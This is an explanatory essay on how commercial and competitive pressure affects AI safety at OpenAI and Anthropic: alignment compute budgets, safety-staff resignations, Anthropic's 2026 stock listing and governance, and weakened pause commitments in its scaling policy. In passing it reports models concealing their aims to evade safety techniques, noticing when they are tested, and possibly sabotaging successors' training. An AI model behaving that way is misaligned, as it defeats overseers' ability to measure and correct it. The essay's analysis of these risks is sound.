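As a company diverts more of its chips from training to alignment research, the delay to training grows faster than the share diverted. A training run that needs 300,000 chip-months takes six months on 50,000 chips and ten months on 30,000. Diverting 40% of the 50,000 chips would therefore delay training by four months, which could be the company's whole lead over its rivals. Diverting 2% would delay it by less than a week, which any company could accept.

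Managers can put a dollar figure on lost sales and a date on a late model. An alignment researcher who asks for the same chips can't offer either, because the benefit is a smaller chance of something going wrong years later. If budgets are set quarterly, the researcher has to win this comparison sixteen times in four years. Computing power for safety tests of a finished model is easier to justify, since the launch may depend on them.

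In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Kokotajlo argues that the top companies should not use their compute to improve models. This would force them to slow down, which he would welcome.

### The end of the team

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that compute became harder to get after this, because nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for it. Another said the shortage went back to the beginning. If so, the boardroom fight may have worsened the shortage but didn't cause it.

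Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute to do crucial research. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". They did not address the 20% in the reply Kahn quotes. They emphasized rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building over theoretical ways to make later ones safe. This emphasis is defensible, and Amodei makes a similar argument when he compares studying the models of 2023 to studying bacteria. But it also shifted effort toward faults detectable before the next launch, which a company already has commercial reasons to fix.

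### What companies spend now

Few public figures exist for 2025 and 2026. The 1–2% figure appeared in April 2026 but describes a team that closed in 2024. It comes from people who wanted more chips, and it covers only that team's share, so it leaves out any computing power OpenAI used to make ChatGPT safe. The figure of 25 employees is for the same team.

More recent figures are mostly for total spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the company's share prospectus. A 20% share, like the one OpenAI promised, would be $160 billion, and even 1% would be $8 billion. The total covers every use of the chips, so readers cannot tell from it how Anthropic divides them.

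Readers might not learn much from a published share either, because it depends so much on what the company counts as safety. The company with 100,000 chips might use 1,000 for research on future systems, 3,000 for testing and monitoring its current model, and 8,000 for training that model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It could then truthfully report 1%, 4% or 12%, depending on which of these uses it counted. InstructGPT, which was both alignment research and product development, would have fallen into the third category.

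Counting people raises the same difficulty, because an engineer may spend the morning making an agent cheat less and the afternoon making it faster. To check any of these figures, an outsider would need the company's records of who used which chips and for what. Companies treat those records as trade secrets, but an embedded evaluator could see them.

### Staff as a counter-pressure

Developers compete for researchers as well as customers, so a researcher who cares about alignment can put pressure on them by threatening to leave. Threats to quit have worked at least once. In OpenAI's early years, its executives discussed raising money by making governments compete with one another, so that each would be afraid not to pay. The *New Yorker* reports that they dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who worked there at the time, thought Altman cared more about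 losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was never serious about the plan.

But employees don't always use this power for safety. In November 2023 they used it to bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had dismissed. Many also own shares in the company, which rise in value when it grows. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the shares of former staff who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he would have it changed.

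Several people left in the autumn of 2026 and gave their reasons in public. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team to join METR, the outside evaluator. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would be too damaging.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, left the AI industry on September 8 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop.

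Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His remark about the plan carries more weight than the 10% figure, which is a personal guess, because he runs the alignment work and had little to gain from admitting that it lacked a plan.

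David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't become a disaster. According to a Taiwanese news report, Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), he also wrote that the industry cannot yet even define alignment clearly.

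OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI had shelved a launch that same week because the model failed its safety tests. But Robinson's complaint is partly about such tests, because models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them.

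### Whether to leave or stay

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He rejects each company's claim that it must win the race because only it would behave well. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

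Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Someone who leaves can no longer examine an unreleased model or argue against launching it, and the company may replace them with someone who worries less. However, Coxon told *Time* that many of his colleagues had stayed out of something close to fatalism, accepting that the race would happen and trying to make their own part of it safe.

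The effect of a resignation depends on who leaves. If someone like Coxon leaves, the company has one fewer person to build the next model, but if a safety researcher leaves, it builds the model just as quickly and checks it less. Bengio's appeal is aimed at people who put safety first, many of whom presumably work on safety already. It would help most if it reached those who train the models, or if so many people left together that the company had to change its plans.

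OpenAI's history suggests that employees have more influence when they threaten to leave than after they go. The employees who objected to the scheme to play governments off against one another still worked at OpenAI when executives dropped it. When Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI closed their team and kept releasing products.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Many of the people who stayed are uneasy too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes debates inside the two companies over unreleased models, based on accounts from more than two dozen sources. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that anyone can safely release the strongest models. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Some people familiar with the models fear that executives will put profit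 first.

"Many" is imprecise, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But Hubinger had said much the same under his own name, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees signed a statement asking the United States to help them pace AI progress.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". In *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) suggests that while governments do nothing, the insiders' worries may be the next best brake. He also points out that insiders see much more than customers do. A single research run at Anthropic produced about ten times as much text in 36 hours as a $200-a-month subscriber could get from a top model in the same time.

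One proposal is for companies to keep their most powerful models internal and sell only products built with them. The companies would lose some sales but could still use the models to develop the next ones. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Staff would also have more work to do, because customers can't report problems with a model they haven't used.

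## Anthropic's stock listing and OpenAI's postponed one

Employees can slow a company down by threatening to leave, but investors mostly want it to grow. Anthropic gained many new investors in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public. A company that does this must publish a prospectus describing its finances, its risks and who controls it, and buyers can sue the company if the prospectus misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus therefore gives outsiders an unusually detailed view of the commercial pressure on a frontier developer.

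### The largest share sale on record

Two days before the sale, Anthropic expected to charge between $70 and $78 a share, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It then charged $83 and sold more shares than planned. Anthropic (2026) put the public sale at $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders received the rest. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

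SpaceX had set the previous record in June with $85.7 billion. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, more than Walmart and nearly as much as Meta, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

The shares opened on November 19 at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97, although American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On the second day they fell back almost to $83 before closing at $88.91, a fifth below the first day's opening price.

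### How a share price reaches a research decision

Investors who paid $83 a share were paying mostly for future sales. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, and the offer price valued the company at about 22 times that annual figure.

Suppose that investors want a return of 10% a year for five years, that the company pays no dividends, and that its growth has slowed by then, so the market values it at eight times its annual revenue. Then

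value needed = $1.5 trillion × 1.1⁵ ≈ $2.4 trillion

revenue needed = $2.4 trillion / 8 ≈ $300 billion a year

Revenue would have to grow by about 35% a year for five years. Anthropic has been growing far faster, but it can't expect to keep that up with today's models, because rivals keep improving theirs and cutting prices. Price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

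Most of Anthropic's computing budget goes toward future models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development.

Anthropic reserves computing power years ahead and must pay for much of it even if its customers use little. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. The company told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments.

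About $70.7 billion of those commitments is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The table shows how much revenue would remain after those payments at different growth rates, starting from third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion. The amounts in the last column would still have to cover salaries and other costs.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue over 12 months | Left after $70.7 billion |
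|---|---|---|
| −10% | $52.5 billion | −$18.2 billion |
| 0% | $67.8 billion | −$2.9 billion |
| 10% | $86.6 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 20% | $109.2 billion | $38.5 billion |
| 47%, as in the third quarter | $194.6 billion | $123.9 billion |

Suppose that revenue growth of 20% a quarter depends on new models, and that the next one is three months late because researchers want to examine it for hidden faults. If revenue stays flat for the first quarter and then grows as before, the year's total falls from $109 billion to $91 billion. An executive who approves the delay has to believe that the examination is worth $18 billion in lost revenue. The computing bill doesn't change, so the amount left after paying it falls by nearly half, from $38.5 billion to about $20 billion.

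Anthropic could afford such a delay, and the listing made waiting easier in the short run. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales after fees. Together these would cover more than three times the $70.7 billion.

The pressure grows over the longer term. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing, and it may need to raise money again. A lower share price would make raising money more expensive and Anthropic's pay less attractive, since part of that pay comes in shares. A falling price can therefore hurt the company even if shareholders never vote against its managers.

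### Why the reported losses differ so much

News reports have described Anthropic both as profitable and as losing tens of billions of dollars. For the third quarter of 2026, all of these results are correct:

| Measure | Result | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | $23.3 billion loss | Mostly a revaluation of convertible notes |
| Operating result | $567 million loss | Leaves out the revaluation |
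| Adjusted operating result | About $2.5 billion profit | Also leaves out pay in shares and charges for matching employees' donations to charity |

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion this way and its shares triple in value, the lender holds something worth about $3 billion. The company then records a $2 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year arose the same way, because investors thought the company was worth more. Mowshowitz calculates that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those six months. Notes no longer need revaluing after they become shares, so these losses should stop.

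The operating loss, $567 million in the third quarter, is more informative. It followed an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company blaming the change mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for donation matching. Computing power rented at short notice costs much more than power reserved for years, but long contracts commit the company to growing.

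Estimates of the commitments have ranged from $417 billion to nearly $900 billion. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion of leases for computing and infrastructure. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. Mowshowitz's $800 billion also came from the October version of the prospectus. A week later, Anthropic gave the figure as $895.4 billion, which includes contracts signed after September.

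### What Anthropic told investors about alignment

Anthropic devoted about 30% of the prospectus to risks. Nolan reports that the company told investors its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model used inside the company could undermine that work or introduce faults into the training of later models.

The company also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". This would be a problem for every remedy that depends on testing, including the audits for flattery that Cheng and colleagues want, because a model that conceals its aims can pass the tests.

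In November Anthropic added a warning that AI may improve its models faster than it can develop safeguards for them. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic admitted that its research had once sped up considerably before it noticed. It expected that future models might "imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", but judged that no current model had. It also told investors it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight.

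Yet Anthropic's business depends on this acceleration. Mowshowitz describes the core of its plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Recursive self-improvement would then both earn the revenue that investors expect and make the models harder to check.

He concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants the rest of its pacing proposals to apply to the whole industry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms behave this way when the danger is large enough for all of them to gain from pacing together but too small for one to gain from pacing alone. A company would also say this to investors who worried that it might give up its lead.

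凤凰网 notes that sceptics may see these warnings about self-improving AI as promotion. Mowshowitz instead suspects that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Anthropic's admission that it was late to notice a past speed-up deserves more weight than the general warnings, because it describes something that happened and makes the company look less in control.

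The prospectus is also incomplete by design. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) points out that it covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders, not to everyone else. It mentions harm to others only where that harm might hurt the company through a lawsuit, a new law or a lost customer. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would have to state, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

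### Who can overrule the shareholders

In an ordinary company, shareholders who want faster growth can vote out the directors. Anthropic's shareholders can't do this, for several reasons.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Directors must also consider the people the company's conduct affects. They may therefore accept lower profits for safety, but the law doesn't specify how much profit to give up.

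The company also divides its votes among five classes of shares, only one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the other four directors | No |
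| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |

Even if every Class A shareholder voted against the founders, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the arrangement was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. It would protect their decision whether they chose to hold back a dangerous model or release it.

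The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic's founders to the company's mission. It has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust can elect four of the seven directors, but it controls the board only if it fills all four seats. In early October 2026 one of those seats was empty, so the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

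Mowshowitz regards the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The three directors it chose fit that description: Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Experienced directors can restrain a reckless executive, but they would depend on Anthropic's researchers to tell them whether a model was misaligned.

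Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust, though the trust agreement itself is not public. Both groups know far more about the models than investors do, and some employees might resign rather than release a model they thought dangerous. But both groups also own shares, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023.

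Anthropic's suppliers also have influence over it. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google owns about 13% of Anthropic, rents it computing power, offers it financing and competes with it. Google's new shares carry no general voting rights, but suppliers' contracts set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that there is no evidence that a supplier has used its contract rights to pressure Anthropic.

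### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and then owned about 26% of the company. Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

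The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The change could not go ahead until it satisfied the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, and they obtained further conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can also order the company to halt a model's release.

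On paper, this gives OpenAI's foundation more direct power over safety than Anthropic's trust, which acts mainly by choosing directors, but the foundation's independence is more doubtful. When the new structure began, the foundation's board and the company's had almost the same members. The foundation also pays for its charitable work with its stake in the company, so halting a profitable model would reduce its wealth, whereas Anthropic's trust has no such stake.

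### Whether anyone can enforce the missions

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, compares these arrangements in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. The report covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is an ordinary for-profit company. Lévesque finds that all three claim to serve humanity but "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favor of financial interest. Lévesque attributes this to the cost of AI, because a company that must keep raising money has to keep investors interested whatever its legal form.

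The comparison is useful because Google is a rough control. If a public benefit corporation with a trust behaves much like Google, the trust isn't achieving much. But three companies are a very small sample. They also compete with one another, so a legal structure that would make a company more careful if it had no rivals might make little difference.

Delaware law also makes the missions hard to enforce. Only shareholders, not the people it harms, can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. They need at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth. Before the listing, 2% of Anthropic would have cost tens of billions of dollars. At the offer price, a group with about 24,100 shares qualifies. Going public therefore made the mission much easier to enforce in court, because a charity with a modest endowment could hold enough shares to sue.

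Such a case would be hard to win. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved the decision. If the board delayed a model for one month when its safety researchers wanted six, a court would probably accept that the directors had balanced the interests, as long as they had considered the researchers' reasons.

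Shareholders would also need evidence that a board neglected alignment, which they can't get if nobody outside the company knows how much computing power the research received. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts and not their results.

OpenAI's mission has stronger public enforcers because the two attorneys general can act without owning shares. But they are elected officials with many other duties, and they would need expert help to judge whether a model was safe.

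### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI had also prepared to sell shares. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes OpenAI's announcement of June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic's, that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to regulators. OpenAI added that "it may be a while". In September, Altman decided not to list the company that year.

There are safety reasons to postpone a listing. A listed company's executives publish results every quarter and see investors' reactions the same day. If OpenAI had to delay a model for six months, its private investors would still learn of the cost, but they couldn't sell their shares as easily, and a fall in the share price would get less press coverage.

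Waiting also makes commercial sense for OpenAI. Anthropic was about to ask many of the same investors for a record sum, and a company that lists later can see how much they were willing to pay. A private company can keep its contracts and research spending secret from its rivals.

OpenAI still needs to grow as a private company. In November 2025 Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, so it had taken on the same kind of obligation as Anthropic without having public shareholders. The public also learns less about OpenAI because it hasn't had to publish a prospectus. Its smaller shareholders can't use the $2 million rule to sue over its mission.

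### What the buyers accepted

Before investors bought shares in Anthropic's listing, the company told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They still paid more than Anthropic had first asked, and their shares can't outvote the founders. They may have read the warnings and bought anyway, perhaps because they thought such a disaster very unlikely.

The price doesn't show that, however, because a disaster that destroyed everything would destroy their other investments too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI makes all shares worthless. If it doesn't, $100 in Anthropic becomes $120, and $100 in a supermarket chain becomes $108. The expected values are

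Anthropic: 0.9 × $120 = $108

supermarket: 0.9 × $108 = $97.20

Anthropic is about 11% better than the supermarket as an investment, exactly as it would be if the risk were zero. A small investor can't reduce the danger by buying the supermarket's shares instead, so the danger doesn't affect which shares to buy. Investors do have a reason to care about an accident that would ruin Anthropic but not the supermarket. Share prices can therefore reflect the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, but hardly the outcome that most worries Hubinger and Coxon.

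The other reading is that the warnings bind no one, since a company can disclose a risk in its prospectus without having to reduce it. If the risk occurs, the warning helps the company defend itself against shareholders who claim it misled them. Anthropic did warn investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", so it recognizes that those statements could hurt it legally. But the warnings don't require it to stop training a model whose alignment it can no longer measure.

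These readings are compatible, and the second matters more for alignment. Investors accepted a company whose founders are allowed, but not required, to put safety ahead of profit. Later that month Anthropic delayed its next training run. Its new shareholders had no vote on the delay, and they would have had none on a decision to train the model sooner.

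## Anthropic's safety policy under pressure from rivals and the Pentagon

Anthropic's founders may put safety ahead of profit, and they think doing so could make other companies safer too. Amodei calls this theory a "race to the top." Its best test is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling catastrophic risks. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe.

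### How a careful company could change its rivals

Amodei explains the theory mainly through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. After a few candidates do so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. For example, a bank that has read one developer's safety report may ask other developers for theirs.

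Job candidates know more about AI than most customers, so they may care about faults that no customer would notice. But before they join, they can judge a company only by what it shows outsiders. A company can therefore attract them with a published policy, but not with careful training methods that it keeps secret.

Amodei thinks that any company can start a race to the top, but that a leading company has more influence. Rivals lose more job candidates and customers to a leader, and its success suggests that safer practices don't ruin a business. Yet a leader also speeds up the field, because its rivals hurry to match each new model. Amodei accepts this and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't check whether the safer practices Anthropic inspired outweigh the speed it added, since nobody knows how fast its rivals would have moved without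 it.

### What rivals copied

Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies with such frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring frontier developers to publish them. Some companies also built filters to block requests for help with biological weapons, as Anthropic had.

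Anthropic can't take all the credit. It based its policy on a framework that METR, then called ARC Evals, was already developing. The British government was also urging companies to adopt such policies in 2023, as Anthropic acknowledged in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Rivals may have been responding to officials as much as to losing recruits.

A safety policy is also unusually easy to copy. It takes little effort to write, and anyone can see whether a company has one. It is much harder to tell whether the company would follow the policy when doing so hurt its business, and Anthropic's policy is the best case to examine.

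### The promise of 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its existing models at level 2. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level required security against theft of the model and safeguards on its use. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply".

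Anthropic also planned a safety margin. It would test a model each time computing power grew fourfold, and the tests were meant to trigger at about a sixth of the computing power at which the model was expected to become dangerous. Suppose danger begins at 600 units, so the tests trigger at 100. A model that doesn't trigger them at 99 units would be tested again at 396, still below 600. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop. If the model had already exceeded the next level, Anthropic would lock it away, and its executives would consider deleting it.

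Anthropic promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it ruled out using a rival's dangerous model as an excuse, in order to avoid a race to the bottom. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic told the British government that the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

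The promise was weaker than it looked, because the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also widened the exception in October 2024. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote now let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

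### What changed in February 2026

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
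| If a rival's model is dangerous | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may take it into account; if this plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic defines them before it trains models that need them | Public goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Test results, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months, also covering some unreleased models |

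Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. It defines such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into a single year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone.
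- **Everyone else is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

Neither situation looks likely. The leading American companies are too evenly matched for Anthropic to be sure of a lead, and one careless competitor would release it from the second promise. Anthropic also promises to try to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs no more, but it doesn't necessarily promise to delay a model to do so.

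Anthropic kept its existing protections, as Williams and Freund emphasize, but changed what it will do when more capable models need stronger ones. The part most relevant to hidden misalignment is a new category called high-stakes sabotage, in which a model widely used inside an AI company tampers with the training of its successors. Anthropic thinks every developer should have to make a strong argument that this won't happen. It expects to meet that standard itself but promises only to report what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them.

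Later revisions changed less. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix of promises that depend on competitors.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results have been ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either, and by the time a longer laboratory study finishes, more powerful models are available. A company that stopped development on such evidence would struggle to persuade anyone else to stop.

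A single company might also be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. The research institute RAND says security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic decided against defining its future safety levels to be easy to meet because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold even when it had, because deciding otherwise might force the company to pause.

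Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. The new policy dropped it and kept only the higher threshold, for models that double the pace of progress. Anthropic had published a report on the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 anyway, so it wasn't hiding the problem, but it removed the lower threshold just as it was losing confidence that its models were below it.

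The higher threshold may not be far off. METR's later estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up comes close to describing it.

A week before the new policy, Amodei admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Whether stopping alone would help

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and some now trust its other commitments less. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise. Breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. If Anthropic had kept it, that would have credibly signaled that the danger was real. A report that admits high risk but justifies the release will attract far less attention.

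Anthropic's defence is that if a careful developer stops, the careless ones set the pace. An invented example shows when this is right. Suppose three companies are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful AI. The careful company's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and each of the others' has a 30% chance. The overall risk is

(10% + 30% + 30%) / 3 ≈ 23%

If the careful company drops out and its rivals carry on as before, the risk rises to 30%. But if the rivals feel less hurried and cut their own risk to 20% each, the overall risk falls to 20%. Dropping out therefore reduces the overall risk if it brings each rival's risk below about 23%. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat when one lab does, and the risk falls. But the model treats all labs as equally careful, so it leaves out the harm that Anthropic fears most.

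Anthropic also assumes that it is more careful than its rivals. Every developer can assume the same about itself, and if all of them do, none will pause. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it conceded that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

A company's promise to stop can be useful even if it never has to stop. Anthropic says its old policy forced it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons by making them a condition of launching new models. It hopes that public goals will have the same effect. By April it had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report. Neither goal would hold up a profitable launch, so meeting them is weak evidence that the new approach works when safety is expensive.

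Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the update but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest than to leave in place a promise that nobody intends to follow. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. They worry that others will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, which would mean Anthropic had started a race to the bottom despite wanting the opposite.

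### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on its rivals. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in the same area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

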